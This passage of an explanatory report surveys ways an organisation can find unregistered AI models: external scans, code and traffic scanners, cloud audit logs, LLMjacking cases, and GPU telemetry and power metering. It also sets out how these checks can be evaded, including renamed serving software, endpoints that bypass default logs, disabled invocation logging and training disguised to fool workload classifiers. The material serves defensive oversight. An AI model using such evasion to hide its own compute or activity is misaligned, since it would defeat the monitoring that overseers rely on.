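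Decoys account for another part. Over half of the servers in the one-day count were on a single Amazon network, and more than 70 per cent of those had 49 or more services open. At Hetzner, the next largest host, no machine had more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were decoys and removed every server with more than 45 services, which halved the total. It then sent two simple questions to the remaining 10,600 servers, and about 1,500 answered at least one. Some of the others may just have been slow, but an open port does not guarantee a usable model. SentinelLABS does not mention removing decoys.

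Hou and colleagues searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for the page titles, reply headers and usual ports of 15 programs. They found 320,102 services. That total is too broad to be a count of models, since it includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that may have no model behind it. It also includes 6,206 entries under one web domain that lead to only two network addresses. FOFA returns stored results, so some of the servers may have been gone by the time of the search.

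None of these counts would include the insurer's twelve instances. A firewall discards connection requests from outside, so the scanner receives no reply, just as it would from an address with no machine behind it. Company machines also tend to have private addresses that work only on the internal network, with hundreds of them sharing one public address. Scanning from outside therefore can't show how many models, if any, are behind an address that doesn't reply. The ratio of exposed to hidden servers is also unknown, so nobody can scale up the public figures to estimate the number of hidden servers.

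The insurer can have its public addresses scanned from outside and treat any model server that responds as urgent because, judging by the decoys, strangers will soon find it too. To count its other model servers, it has to scan from inside the network, and from several places if internal firewalls divide it.

### Source code and outgoing traffic

The best evidence that an organisation uses a model hosted by an outside company is often the code that calls it. Code scanners search for the names of known models and for the libraries that connect to their providers. In its sample output, *AIROM* reports the hosted model gpt-4.1 on line 15 of a particular file, with a confidence of 0.85. A reviewer can then open the file and check the match.

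Cisco's *AI BOM* covers seven programming languages, along with container images and cloud accounts. It can recognise the structure of an agent in Python, but in the other six languages it mostly looks for imported libraries and model names written out in full. A language model then confirms or rejects every candidate. The main scan will not run without one, so the insurer would have to register that model too.

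Code scanners need read access to every repository, and they miss scripts that never leave an employee's laptop. They can also misidentify the provider. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 unofficial resellers of model access through the code behind 187 research papers. That code keeps the official model's name but sends requests to the reseller's address. If one of the insurer's programmers did the same, a scan for model names would report a well-known provider while customers' medical details went to an unknown reseller. The scanner should report the address that receives the requests as well as the model name.

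Traffic records show where requests go. The insurer can collect DNS lookups from its own name servers, or connection records from a firewall or web proxy, and compare the destinations with a list of AI providers. This works well for staff who open a popular chatbot in a browser at the office, but less well for agents, as Canale and Soulis (2026) explain in *Detecting Shadow AI*. The traffic is encrypted and often passes through content delivery networks that also carry unrelated websites. An aggregator, a service that resells many providers' models through one address, hides which model is in use. The network record does not show which program on the laptop opened the connection. A laptop on a home network may bypass the insurer's equipment, and a local model sends no outside traffic. For models in the insurer's own cloud account, the cloud provider's records are usually a better source.

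Canale and Soulis avoid some of these problems by collecting the evidence on the laptop. Their open-source Windows tool, Agent Detector, runs every hour with full system privileges. It matches open connections to a list of 184 addresses and address patterns for AI services, using the computer's cache of recent DNS lookups. It also reads the configuration files in which many agents list their tools, so it can find an agent that is installed but idle, but it does not read the content of prompts or other files. If a provider uses a shared delivery network, the tool can identify the connection only for the one to five minutes that the lookup stays in the cache.

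### Why names catch the careless

Forgotten chatbots and employees' experiments tend to keep their default names because nobody had a reason to change them. An intruder who wants to hide a model can easily change the program's name, image label and port without affecting how well the model works. The structure of a weights file is harder to disguise because the serving software must be able to read it, but someone who controls that software can change both.

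Security teams have usually detected malware by looking at what a program does. Canale and Soulis argue that this is not enough for agents. They describe a program by its behaviour, such as which programs it starts and when it connects to the network, and its identity, such as product names and the services it connects to. If an agent and an ordinary script have the same behaviour but different identities, a detector that uses only behaviour can't tell them apart, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script.

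It is easy to construct "behavioural twins", pairs of programs that look much the same from outside although only one uses a model. For example, a script that calls a model and runs commands resembles one that calls a software download site and runs commands, and developers' computers are full of the second kind. In a test on one workstation, two simple behaviour-based rules flagged every harmless twin, while Agent Detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none.

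The argument is sound but limited, because real agents may differ from ordinary scripts in ways the two rules ignored, such as the timing of a model's answer as it arrives. Canale and Soulis leave a stronger behavioural detector to future work. Their own solution again depends on names, so someone who disguises the service can escape the check. They acknowledge that Agent Detector, which is meant for staff who are not hiding anything, "cannot win against a determined local administrator". Measurements of GPU use do not depend on names and can reveal some of what it misses.

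### Survey figures and recall tests

Many of the alarming survey figures on shadow AI come from companies with something to sell. Canale and Soulis cite several, including figures from Microsoft and IBM, which both sell security software. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 75 per cent of knowledge workers used generative AI at work, and 78 per cent of those users brought their own tools, which is about 58 per cent of all knowledge workers. IBM's 2025 study found that one in five organisations had suffered a breach involving shadow AI, but it sampled only organisations that had already had a breach.

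The insurer wants to know how many models are running on company machines, and the surveys are also poor evidence of that because they count users of shadow AI. An employee who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot is counted but runs no model on those machines. A 2025 global study of 48,000 people found that 61 per cent had avoided revealing their use of AI, so self-reported figures could be too low. The surveys are still decent evidence that registers based on staff declarations will be incomplete.

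A seller of discovery software reports that security programmes see "roughly a third of their organization's real AI footprint", which looks more like a measurement of recall. But the seller studied its own customers, who may have bought the software because they suspected a problem. The "real" footprint is presumably what the seller's software found, so if the software found only half of what was there, the customers had been seeing about a sixth.

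As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent test of the recall of commercial shadow-AI detectors. Cisco includes a command that customers can use to measure its scanner's recall if they prepare a list of known components, but it gives no scores of its own.

Canale and Soulis ran the closest thing to a public test of Agent Detector. They set up 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, and repeated the test five times. The tool detected every agent in most of the runs. However, the sample was small, and a detector with a true recall of 78 per cent would find all 12 agents about one time in twenty. The agents were also built for the test rather than drawn from real offices. Agent Detector missed agents that ran only briefly, reached a model through an unlisted relay or ran inside a Linux environment on the same laptop.

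The tool also detected an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three. If each hourly scan had an independent one-in-three chance of detecting the agent, the tool would detect it at least once in an eight-hour day about 96 per cent of the time. But scans run on the hour could miss a job all week if it runs for only a few minutes at ten past each hour, so the insurer should vary the times of its scans.

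## Using cloud audit logs to find models, and what the logs leave out

The large cloud providers keep audit logs for every customer. These logs can show who set up a model, who called it and sometimes what they asked. The insurer can read them without installing anything on its machines, but it has to turn many of them on first, and the provider can't supply entries from before they were turned on.

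### Changes, uses and content

Cloud logs fall into roughly three types: records of a model being set up, records of each call to it and, in rare cases, records of what those calls contained.

A change record shows that someone created, altered or deleted a resource, such as an endpoint or a rented machine. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls these records management events, Microsoft Azure keeps them in its activity log, and Google Cloud keeps them in Admin Activity logs. All three providers write these logs by default. The logs are small because customers change resources far less often than their programs send requests.

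A usage record shows that a program sent a request to a resource, when it did so, and under which account. A busy model can generate millions of these records a month, so cloud providers mostly leave it to customers to turn this logging on. A content record holds the text of the request and the answer.

To find a model that staff had to set up, the insurer mostly needs records of changes. A hosted model may need no setup, because the provider has already loaded it and any account with permission can call it, so a record of use may be the only sign of it. The content of prompts rarely helps to find a model, but the security team wants it afterwards to learn whose details were included.

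### Defaults, retention and cost

This table shows which log holds each piece of evidence, and whether it is on by default.

| What happened | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone enabled a hosted model | Management event: on | Activity log: on | Admin Activity log: on, if enabling took a separate step |
| Someone created an endpoint | Management event: on | Activity log: on | Admin Activity log: on |
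| A program called a model | Management event (on) or data event (off), depending on the address | Request and response log: off | Data Access log: off |
| The text of the request and answer | Invocation log: off | Needs a separate gateway | Request-response log: off |

CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, handles calls to models on Bedrock, the AWS service for hosted models, differently depending on which of two addresses a program uses. At the older address, bedrock-runtime, an ordinary model call is a management event, which AWS logs free. At the newer one, bedrock-mantle, the same call is a data event, and the customer has to turn on logging and pay for it, as AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains.

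According to Elastic's *Azure OpenAI Integration*, Azure's own logs, including the one called "Request and Response", leave out the inputs and outputs. A customer who wants fuller logging has to use API Management, a separate Azure service that requests pass through. Azure doesn't store any of its per-request logs until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, which Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* describes as a choice of which categories to collect and where to send them.

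| Log | How long it lasts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AWS management events | 90 days, or longer in the customer's own storage | Free, with one free copy to storage; $2 per 100,000 for further copies |
| AWS data events | As long as the customer stores them | $0.10 per 100,000, plus storage |
| AWS invocation logs | Depends on the customer's storage settings | Storage charges |
| Azure activity log | 90 days | Free |
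| Azure per-request logs | Depends on where the customer sends them | Depends on volume and destination |
| Google Admin Activity logs | 400 days | Free |
| Google Data Access logs | 30 days, or up to ten years in a project | $0.50 per gigabyte after the first 50 each month; $0.01 per gigabyte a month after 30 days |
| Google request-response logs | Depends on the customer's database settings | Database charges |

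Like the logs on staff computers, cloud logs can miss forgotten models if they don't go back far enough. AWS keeps entries for 90 days for free, and customers can keep them longer by creating a trail, a setting that copies events into their own storage. Google keeps entries for 400 days, and customers can't shorten that period. To find models older than the logs, the insurer needs the provider's list of resources that exist today, which an administrator can download from the same account.

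A search of the logs can also come back empty because the person searching lacks permission to see the relevant entries. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* notes that someone with only the basic Logs Viewer role can't read Data Access entries in their default location, so an auditor with that role could find no calls to a model that receives thousands a day.

### A call to a hosted model

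Suppose the insurer's lawyers switch from their outside provider to a Claude model on Bedrock, and one of their agents sends it a contract to check. The agent uses the bedrock-runtime address and receives the answer as a stream, a few words at a time.

1. AWS writes a management event for the call. It contains the agent's account, the time, the internet address the call came from, the software that made it and the name of the model.
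2. When the answer is complete, AWS writes another event with the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In the example in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, the model read 18,694 tokens and wrote 356. This event also gives the region where the model ran, which can differ from the region that recorded the call.
3. If the insurer has turned on invocation logging, AWS stores the contract and the answer along with the caller's identity.

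Counting both of the first two events gives twice as many calls as the agent made. AWS tells customers to count only the entries marked as API calls.

With the default settings, the insurer can find out that the lawyers' agent used this model and roughly how much, but not which contract the agent sent. If the lawyers had built the agent with Bedrock's agent service, the default logs would also omit requests to the agent itself, because AWS logs those only as data events.

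If the lawyers' programmers switch the agent to bedrock-mantle, its calls no longer appear in the default log. Turning on data events restores the record of each call but not the text. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* notes that invocation logging, which would capture the text, doesn't currently cover that address. Saved searches also need changing, because events from bedrock-mantle have a different source name. A dashboard that filters on the old name could show the lawyers' use of AI falling to zero even if it had increased.

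On Google Cloud, the same call would leave no audit entry under the default settings. With Data Access logs on, Google records the caller's account and internet address, the model and the type of request, but not the text. The insurer can save the text to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, by turning that on for each model and location, but those records don't include the caller's account or address. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* compares four logs of model use, and none includes both the caller and the text. The insurer would have to match entries from two logs to find out who asked what, which gets hard when forty agents are calling at once.

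Google's content logs can also be incomplete by design. Customers can save money by logging only a sample of requests, such as one in ten. A sample is fine for checking the quality of answers, but an investigator may need a prompt that wasn't logged. Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* adds that the log leaves out any request and answer that together exceed 10 megabytes.

### A model on a rented machine

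A pricing analyst at the insurer might instead rent a machine with several GPUs on Google Cloud, download Heron 70B from Hugging Face and start vLLM.

Google writes an Admin Activity entry when the analyst creates the machine. The entry gives the analyst's account, the time and the machine's settings. The security team can usually tell from the settings that the machine has GPUs. Google writes another entry when the analyst deletes the machine.

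Nothing that happens between these two entries has to appear in the audit log. The machine downloads the weights from Hugging Face, vLLM runs like any other program, and colleagues send their questions straight to the machine's network address, all without a request to Google's AI service. An analyst who used the same machine to render video would leave the same two entries. If the weights came from the insurer's own cloud storage, reading them would also create a Data Access entry, provided the insurer had turned on those entries for storage.

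The security team can still use the creation entry to work out which machine to scan from the inside and how many GPU-hours to expect on the bill.

When a group of machines grows automatically to meet demand, Google records each addition in a System Event log, which covers actions by Google's own systems. A search of the Admin Activity log alone would find the group but miss the machines added later.

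### Models that staff load on a managed service

Cloud providers also offer a middle option, where staff supply the weights and the provider manages the machines. On SageMaker, its service for this, AWS logs a management event when someone creates a model or an endpoint. The model event includes the name of the container image, so the insurer can search for familiar names such as vLLM, though this has the usual weaknesses of searching by name. AWS logs calls to the endpoint only as data events and omits the request parameters, so the insurer could learn that an employee called an endpoint 10,000 times last week, but nothing about what the requests contained.

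Google's equivalent is Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* lists creating an endpoint and deploying a model to it among the actions the platform always logs. Google runs the deployed model in a tenant project, a separate area it manages for the customer.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explored these tenant projects and found two flaws, described in *ModeLeak*. The first let anyone with permission to create a custom training job gain the powers of the Google service account that ran such jobs, which could read all of the customer project's storage and data tables. The second let a tampered model, once deployed, copy every other model deployed in the same project. The researchers also obtained the extra weights from fine-tuned language models, which Google didn't let customers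 export. They worked in their own test environment, and Google has since fixed both flaws.

Both attacks began with something data scientists do every week, so the log entry would have looked normal. A Google Cloud project receives logs only for its own resources, so the customer might well not have seen what the tampered model did in the tenant project. An approved account deploying a model is weak evidence that the model is harmless. The insurer should check where the weights and the container image came from before anyone deploys them.

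### Accounts and regions that nobody watches

Each Google Cloud project holds its own logs, but an aggregated sink can collect them from every project in the organisation. An organisation trail does the same for AWS accounts. Neither covers an account that a manager opened with a company credit card outside the insurer's organisation, so an expense claim is a better clue to those accounts. Google's express mode also lets developers call models with a key and no project, and the customer gets no Data Access log of those calls.

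The same problem arises when staff rent GPUs from a smaller company, since AWS, Azure and Google have no reason to log a machine that isn't theirs. Before signing a contract, the insurer should ask the smaller company whether it records who starts each machine, how long it keeps the records and whether customers can export them.

Even in accounts that the insurer monitors, it can miss activity in some regions. The free AWS history and the setting for invocation logs each cover one region at a time. A trail created through the AWS website covers every region, but a trail created from the command line may cover only one. If the insurer works in Ireland and logs only that region, it will miss an intruder who calls models in Oregon. Blocking the regions it doesn't use would be simpler than monitoring them.

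Google doesn't write audit entries for resources that anyone can reach without signing in. It says this protects users' identities. If a team made a folder of fine-tuned weights public by mistake, the audit log wouldn't show who had downloaded them.

### AI inside other products

Staff increasingly use models through products they think of as search engines, office software or programming tools. These products often write to different logs from the provider's main AI service. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports an example in Gemini Enterprise, Google's search and chat product for companies. Google doesn't record the data users read and write during chats unless an administrator turns on Data Access logs for the Discovery Engine service. Recording the prompts and answers requires another setting in the product's own control panel.

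Google Cloud's *Business AI Code audit logging* shows the same pattern for a coding assistant, whose requests count as Data Access entries under another service name. Amazon Q Business, an AWS assistant for office workers, needs its own data events. An administrator who turned on logging only for Bedrock and Agent Platform would miss all three products, but could reasonably believe the logging was complete.

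These products at least come from companies whose logs the insurer already reads. If a claims-handling package from another supplier sends text to a model, the call comes from the supplier's cloud account, so the supplier gets the log entry and the insurer again has to read contracts to find out about the model.

### Shared credentials and late entries

Shared API keys hide who made a call, just as shared accounts do. Google attributes every request made with a standard Google Cloud API key to the service account behind that key. IP addresses might help tell the callers apart, unless they all run on the same machine.

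AWS customers have a similar problem when several employees use the same role, a set of permissions that people or programs can take on temporarily. AWS's *Monitoring and auditing with CloudTrail* (2026) describes a SageMaker setting that adds the individual user's ID to the log. Callers can also label their Bedrock requests, for example with a team name. These labels are useful for dividing up the bill, but they shouldn't count as proof of identity because the callers write them.

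Log entries usually arrive within minutes, which is fast enough for an inventory, but an agent can make thousands of calls before anyone reads the first entry. AWS services also deliver events to CloudTrail only on a "best effort basis", according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock events*, so a missing entry is some evidence, but not proof, that nothing happened.

### Stolen keys and LLMjacking

*LLMjacking* (2024), a report by the cloud security company Sysdig, gave a name to the use of stolen cloud credentials to call hosted models. Sysdig had found an intruder who took credentials from a web server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and tried to use them to access Claude models in Bedrock. Sysdig estimated that an attack like this could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day in the worst case, where the intruder uses up the account's limits in every available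 region.

CloudTrail did show the intruder using the stolen account to make test calls to models, some of which failed, and to check whether invocation logging was on.

Permiso, another security company, investigated similar thefts for several customers. None had turned on invocation logging, so the investigators could see that someone was calling the models but couldn't read the prompts. Permiso then deliberately exposed one of its own AWS keys with logging on. In *When AI Gets Hijacked* (2024), it reported more than 75,000 successful calls in two days. Almost all of them were sexual role-play, apparently from users of an online chat service running on other people's accounts.

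A register would not have helped much in these cases, because the model and the account could both have been on it. The useful signs are changes in how a key is used, such as calls from a new country, calls to a model its owner has never needed, or a sudden hundredfold rise in tokens read. The default log on bedrock-runtime contains all of these details. An insurer whose programs use bedrock-mantle, or Google Cloud without Data Access logs, would probably first notice the theft on its bill.

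Intruders may also interfere with the logging. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, a ready-made search rule, raises an alert when anyone deletes or replaces the settings for invocation logs. AWS records these changes as management events, and the insurer should rarely need to make them, so someone can check every alert. It also helps to keep a copy of the logs in an account that the people and agents recorded in them can't alter. AWS delivers invocation logs only to storage in the same account and region, so the insurer has to arrange that copy itself.

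### Which settings to change, and the price

Suppose all forty of the insurer's agents used hosted models and each made 5,000 calls a day. That comes to 6 million calls a month. The table shows the estimated monthly cost of logging those calls on AWS and Google Cloud at list prices, assuming about two kilobytes per audit entry and roughly 76 kilobytes per conversation, as in the AWS example.

| Setting | What the insurer gains | Monthly cost |
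|---|---|---|
| One AWS trail for all accounts and regions | Changes and bedrock-runtime calls from more than 90 days ago | Storage only |
| AWS data events for models, endpoints and agents | Calls through bedrock-mantle, SageMaker and Bedrock agents | About $6, plus storage |
| Google Data Access logs for every AI service | Calls to hosted models, endpoints and assistants | Nothing within the free allowance, otherwise about $6 |
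| An Azure diagnostic setting on every AI resource | Individual calls | Depends on volume and destination |
| A separate account for each agent | Which agent made each call | Staff time |
| AWS invocation logs, sent to the CloudWatch log service | Prompts and answers on bedrock-runtime | About $210 |

Administrators can apply the Azure setting through Azure Policy so they don't have to remember it for each new resource. On Google Cloud, they should also extend the 30-day retention period. Keeping a year of these entries would add little more than a dollar a month.

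Duplicate trails are a more likely source of an unexpected bill. AWS charges $2 per 100,000 extra copies of management events, and calls to bedrock-runtime count as management events. If the insurer kept an old single-account trail alongside the new one, the second copy of 6 million calls would cost $120 a month. It could cost $240 if the agents streamed their answers, because each streamed call produces two events. The insurer should delete the old trail once the new one works.

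None of these settings would show what the analyst's rented machine is running. For everything else, cost is a poor reason to leave records of use turned off. The insurer has a better reason to be cautious about logging content, because invocation logs would put customers' medical details and the lawyers' confidential advice in one more place where someone could steal them. AWS turns these logs on for a whole account and region, so to log the claims agents' conversations without the lawyers', the insurer would have to move the lawyers' agents to a separate account.

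## Comparing the computing power used with the jobs on record

Audit logs show almost nothing of what the pricing analyst's rented machine does, but its GPUs still draw electricity and somebody still pays for them. A model also needs the same amount of memory under a false name. An organisation can therefore add up what its GPUs did, subtract the work it can account for, and investigate the rest. This method misses small models that run on a laptop's ordinary processor, but large models need GPUs to run at a useful speed.

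### The daily balance

The unit is the GPU-hour, one GPU in use for one hour. In this calculation an idle GPU counts too, on a line of its own:

measured GPU-hours = registered jobs + idle time + overhead + unexplained remainder

Suppose the insurer's parent group owns a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, which provides 24,000 GPU-hours a day. A record of how those hours were used on one day might look like this.

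| Line | GPU-hours | Where the figure comes from | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured total | 24,000 | GPU telemetry, the readings each GPU gives of its own activity | Administrators of the machines |
| Registered jobs | 16,800 | The job scheduler, which assigns GPUs to jobs, matched with the register | Cluster administrators, and whoever describes the job |
| Idle time | 6,000 | GPU telemetry | Administrators of the machines |
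| Overhead, such as tests and restarts | 840 | Maintenance records | The engineers who keep them |
| Unexplained remainder | 360 | Subtraction | Anyone who can alter another line |

A building's electricity meter and a cloud provider's invoices provide a check from outside the cluster, because an administrator who edits the telemetry usually can't edit them. The invoices also cover machines without telemetry, such as the analyst's, but the provider charges the same for idle hours as for busy ones.

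Overhead needs its own records. If the engineers simply enter whatever figure makes the books balance, the remainder will always be zero.

### Readings without a job

Telemetry doesn't usually show which job a GPU was working on, so someone has to match it with the scheduler's records. Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) did this for a month of work on Perlmutter, a US research supercomputer with about 7,000 GPUs, in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*. The telemetry was recorded every ten seconds, and each reading identified the machine, the GPU and the time. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, recorded which machines each job used and when it started and ended. Matching the two let the researchers analyse 75,703 jobs.

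The researchers first deleted every reading that matched no job. That makes sense in a study of jobs, but those readings are the most useful for an inventory. They also removed jobs that kept their GPUs busy less than 1 per cent of the time, and a forgotten chatbot would show similarly low use. A company that adopts this method should save the readings it filters out and give them to its security team.

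Some clusters never collect those readings. MIT's Supercloud cluster published power data only for GPUs assigned to a job, so *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) had to assume that every other GPU drew 40 watts. If someone had run a model on one of those GPUs without using the scheduler, the data would not show it. The GPU timestamps also used US Eastern time and were five hours out of step with the job records until 14 March 2021, when US clocks changed. An error like that would make approved work look unexplained in a daily balance.

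### What 2 per cent can hide

If the group's measured computing use and its job records normally agree to within 2 per cent, then 480 GPU-hours a day, or 20 GPUs running all day, can go unnoticed. The remainder of 360 GPU-hours in the table is below that level, so it would not raise concern.

The compressed version of Heron 70B is about 35 gigabytes, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Running all day, it would use 24 GPU-hours, or 0.1 per cent of the fleet's daily total. The computing power used by twenty unrecorded copies could fall within the comparison's normal error.

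Comparing the computing power used with the jobs on record machine by machine lowers this threshold. With eight GPUs to a machine, the group has 125 machines, and each provides 192 GPU-hours a day. Two per cent of that is less than 4 GPU-hours, while the compressed Heron would use 24 GPU-hours, or 12.5 per cent of its machine's total.

But this assumes that the job records match actual use as closely on one machine as across the whole fleet, and errors on different machines partly cancel out in the fleet total. If the errors were independent, a 2 per cent error for the fleet would correspond to about 22 per cent for one machine (2 × √125), or 43 GPU-hours a day, which is enough to hide Heron on any one day. Averaging over a week would cut the error to about 16 GPU-hours a day, and Heron would probably be detectable. The group can measure its own errors from a few weeks of records.

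A simpler test for GPUs with no assigned job is to check whether their memory is empty. A forgotten model that receives no requests does no calculations, so a balance based on activity would count its GPU as idle. Its weights would still occupy 35 gigabytes of memory, and the standard telemetry includes memory in use. A power meter would be much less helpful. In one set of measurements on an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, the lowest idle reading was 63 watts with nothing loaded and 73 watts with a program and its data in memory.

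The memory test gets harder when the hidden model shares a GPU with an approved job. Perlmutter gives every job at least four GPUs, even if the user asks for one, and the median job of that size kept its GPUs busy only 38 per cent of the time. Cankur and colleagues found that 55 per cent of jobs requesting 80-gigabyte GPUs never used more than half the memory. That leaves at least 40 gigabytes free, enough for the compressed Heron. The scheduler would already have counted those GPU-hours under the approved job.

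### Checking the total against the electricity meter

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that an NVIDIA H100 GPU and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt, and that cooling adds another 30 to 110 per cent. A thousand of these GPUs would draw about a megawatt before cooling. A common class of billing meter is accurate to 0.5 per cent, or 5 kilowatts at that load, so the main meter could miss five busy GPUs. A separate meter on each eight-GPU server would make a single busy GPU easy to detect.

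Electricity companies already use this kind of comparison to find theft, since the power entering a line should equal the sum of the meter readings along it, apart from small losses. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared readings from about 9,000 devices to locate the theft, and eventually cut annual theft by more than 80 per cent. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, so the growers were much easier to find than a single GPU would be. A load behind the meter of a large, legitimate customer would be even harder to detect, and Parshall concludes that finding one would take physical inspections.

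### When a registered job is something else

A registered job that runs something other than its description creates no gap between the computing power measured and the computing power on record. If a job listed as video processing is really serving Heron on one GPU for a day, the telemetry and the scheduler both show 24 GPU-hours, and more accurate meters would not expose the false description.

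Electricity use reflects how much work a GPU does in each hour, but it is an imprecise measure because the energy needed for one operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on A100 GPUs. Changing the number format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and changing the numbers themselves altered it by a factor of almost 2, since multiplying zeros uses little energy. An inspector who can't see these details has to allow each job as much energy as its most energy-intensive honest version would use. If the actual version uses less, the difference could power hidden work.

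The researchers calculate how much hidden work a meter could miss, as a multiple of what the GPU could do in the declared number format. Their main case has declared work in a 16-bit format that takes up a share *h* of the GPU's capacity, and hidden work in a faster 8-bit format. The answer is the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − *h*)

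In the energy limit, 2.19 and 1.10 are the most and least energy a declared operation uses, in picojoules, and 0.51 is the least a hidden one uses. The 0.26 allows for variation in the GPU's idle power. The time limit applies because hidden work has to fit into the time the declared job leaves free, though it can run at up to twice the speed. The worst case comes when *h* is about 0.42 and both limits are 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the GPU's entire declared capacity. This is a cautious upper limit, but the researchers also built real runs that hid as much as 0.41 of that capacity while using the same energy as a run with no hidden work.

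The limit falls to 0.34 if the inspector knows the GPU's clock speed and can repeat the declared job on similar hardware. It falls further to 0.071 if the hidden work is also ordinary language-model computation, and to 0.059 with a narrower range for idle power. Kimpson and colleagues note that outside inspectors have no reliable way to observe the clock speed yet. The insurer's group can read it from its own telemetry, provided it trusts the people who administer the machines.

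### Recognising a job by how it uses the GPU

To catch a false description, the group has to look at the pattern of activity. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was an early public test of this approach. The researchers ran and labelled 3,430 jobs that trained 26 kinds of neural network, mostly for analysing images. They took a minute of readings for each GPU from seven sensors, including power, temperature and memory in use, and used standard classifiers to identify the kind of network. The best accuracy was 93 per cent on a minute from the middle of the job but only 83 per cent on the first minute, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way.

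The classifiers were tested only on the 26 networks they had been trained to recognise, and nobody had altered a job to disguise it. An unapproved model could easily be outside those 26.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) asked a simpler question, whether a GPU is training a model, and tried much harder to fool the classifier. They made 1,404 recordings on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, using nine readings that the GPUs provide once a second. The recorded jobs included training, inference (using a finished model to answer requests), video processing and cryptocurrency mining. A random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, was right 98.2 per cent of the time. Training has a physical signature because calculating how to change the weights takes about twice as much computation as running the model forward.

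The false-alarm rate was about 3 per cent. If that rate applies to each half-minute of readings, a GPU in legitimate use would trigger about 88 alarms a day, so a company would have to wait for several alarms in a row before investigating.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training jobs and improving the classifier. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs detected between 6 and 96 per cent of the first round's disguises. After it was trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. Results were mixed for disguises missing from its training data, which are the more useful test. In the last round, the researchers designed disguises around the classifier's inner workings, and it detected between 43 and 87 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent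 of it.

This classifier could alert the insurer if someone used the claims model's GPUs for fine-tuning. It probably wouldn't help detect an unapproved language model that only answers questions, because it would correctly label both that model and the approved one as "not training".

A classifier that also separates inference from other computing would be more useful for an inventory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, built one using a current probe clamped around the power cables of an H200 GPU. They recorded 17 open models and 25 kinds of other work in five-second samples, taking ten million readings a second. The classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it hadn't been trained on. In principle it could show that a job listed as video processing is running a language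 model, but so far it has been demonstrated on only one GPU in a laboratory.

The study used a probe because an administrator can forge telemetry or replay old readings, and no classifier can correct for false data. The probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to install and guard it, and it can still be fooled by training disguised as inference. Of the four disguises tested, the hardest to detect mixed a light form of fine-tuning with ordinary requests. A classifier whose training data included only the other three disguises caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the brief drop in power when a model's weights are updated raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

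*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) suggests giving the GPU test calculations and timing its responses, which also avoids relying on telemetry. A slow response can indicate that something else is using the memory. The method still lacks formal thresholds for deciding when a response is too slow.

### One meter for the whole building

A probe on every GPU would be expensive, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter could detect. When many GPUs train one model, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. The paper's method follows that rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

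The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of disguised training runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computing needed for training by 93 to 267 per cent. However, all the power data came from a simulation, and other machinery with a regular cycle can set off the detector. The insurer faces a further problem, because a model answering customers' questions has no steady rhythm for the detector to follow.

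### Identifying the model, or checking for approved work

Distinguishing one language model from another takes more detailed measurements. sept-usc's *Wave*, research code tested on three types of NVIDIA GPU, uses performance counters inside the GPU. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it identifies families of inference work with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but collecting the counters adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. That might be acceptable for a spot check, but not for a service that staff handling claims are waiting for.

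More public data may lead to cheaper methods. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) contains recordings of the power drawn by A100, H100 and H200 GPUs during fine-tuning and inference with models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. These models are much closer to what companies now run than the image networks in the MIT data.

Another approach is to check whether the work resembles something on the register, without identifying it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learned the patterns of current drawn by one H200 while it read prompts, generated answers and sat idle, and flagged anything different. Although the detector was given no examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second recordings that contained hidden training. In a separate day of monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary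 requests, typically within three seconds.

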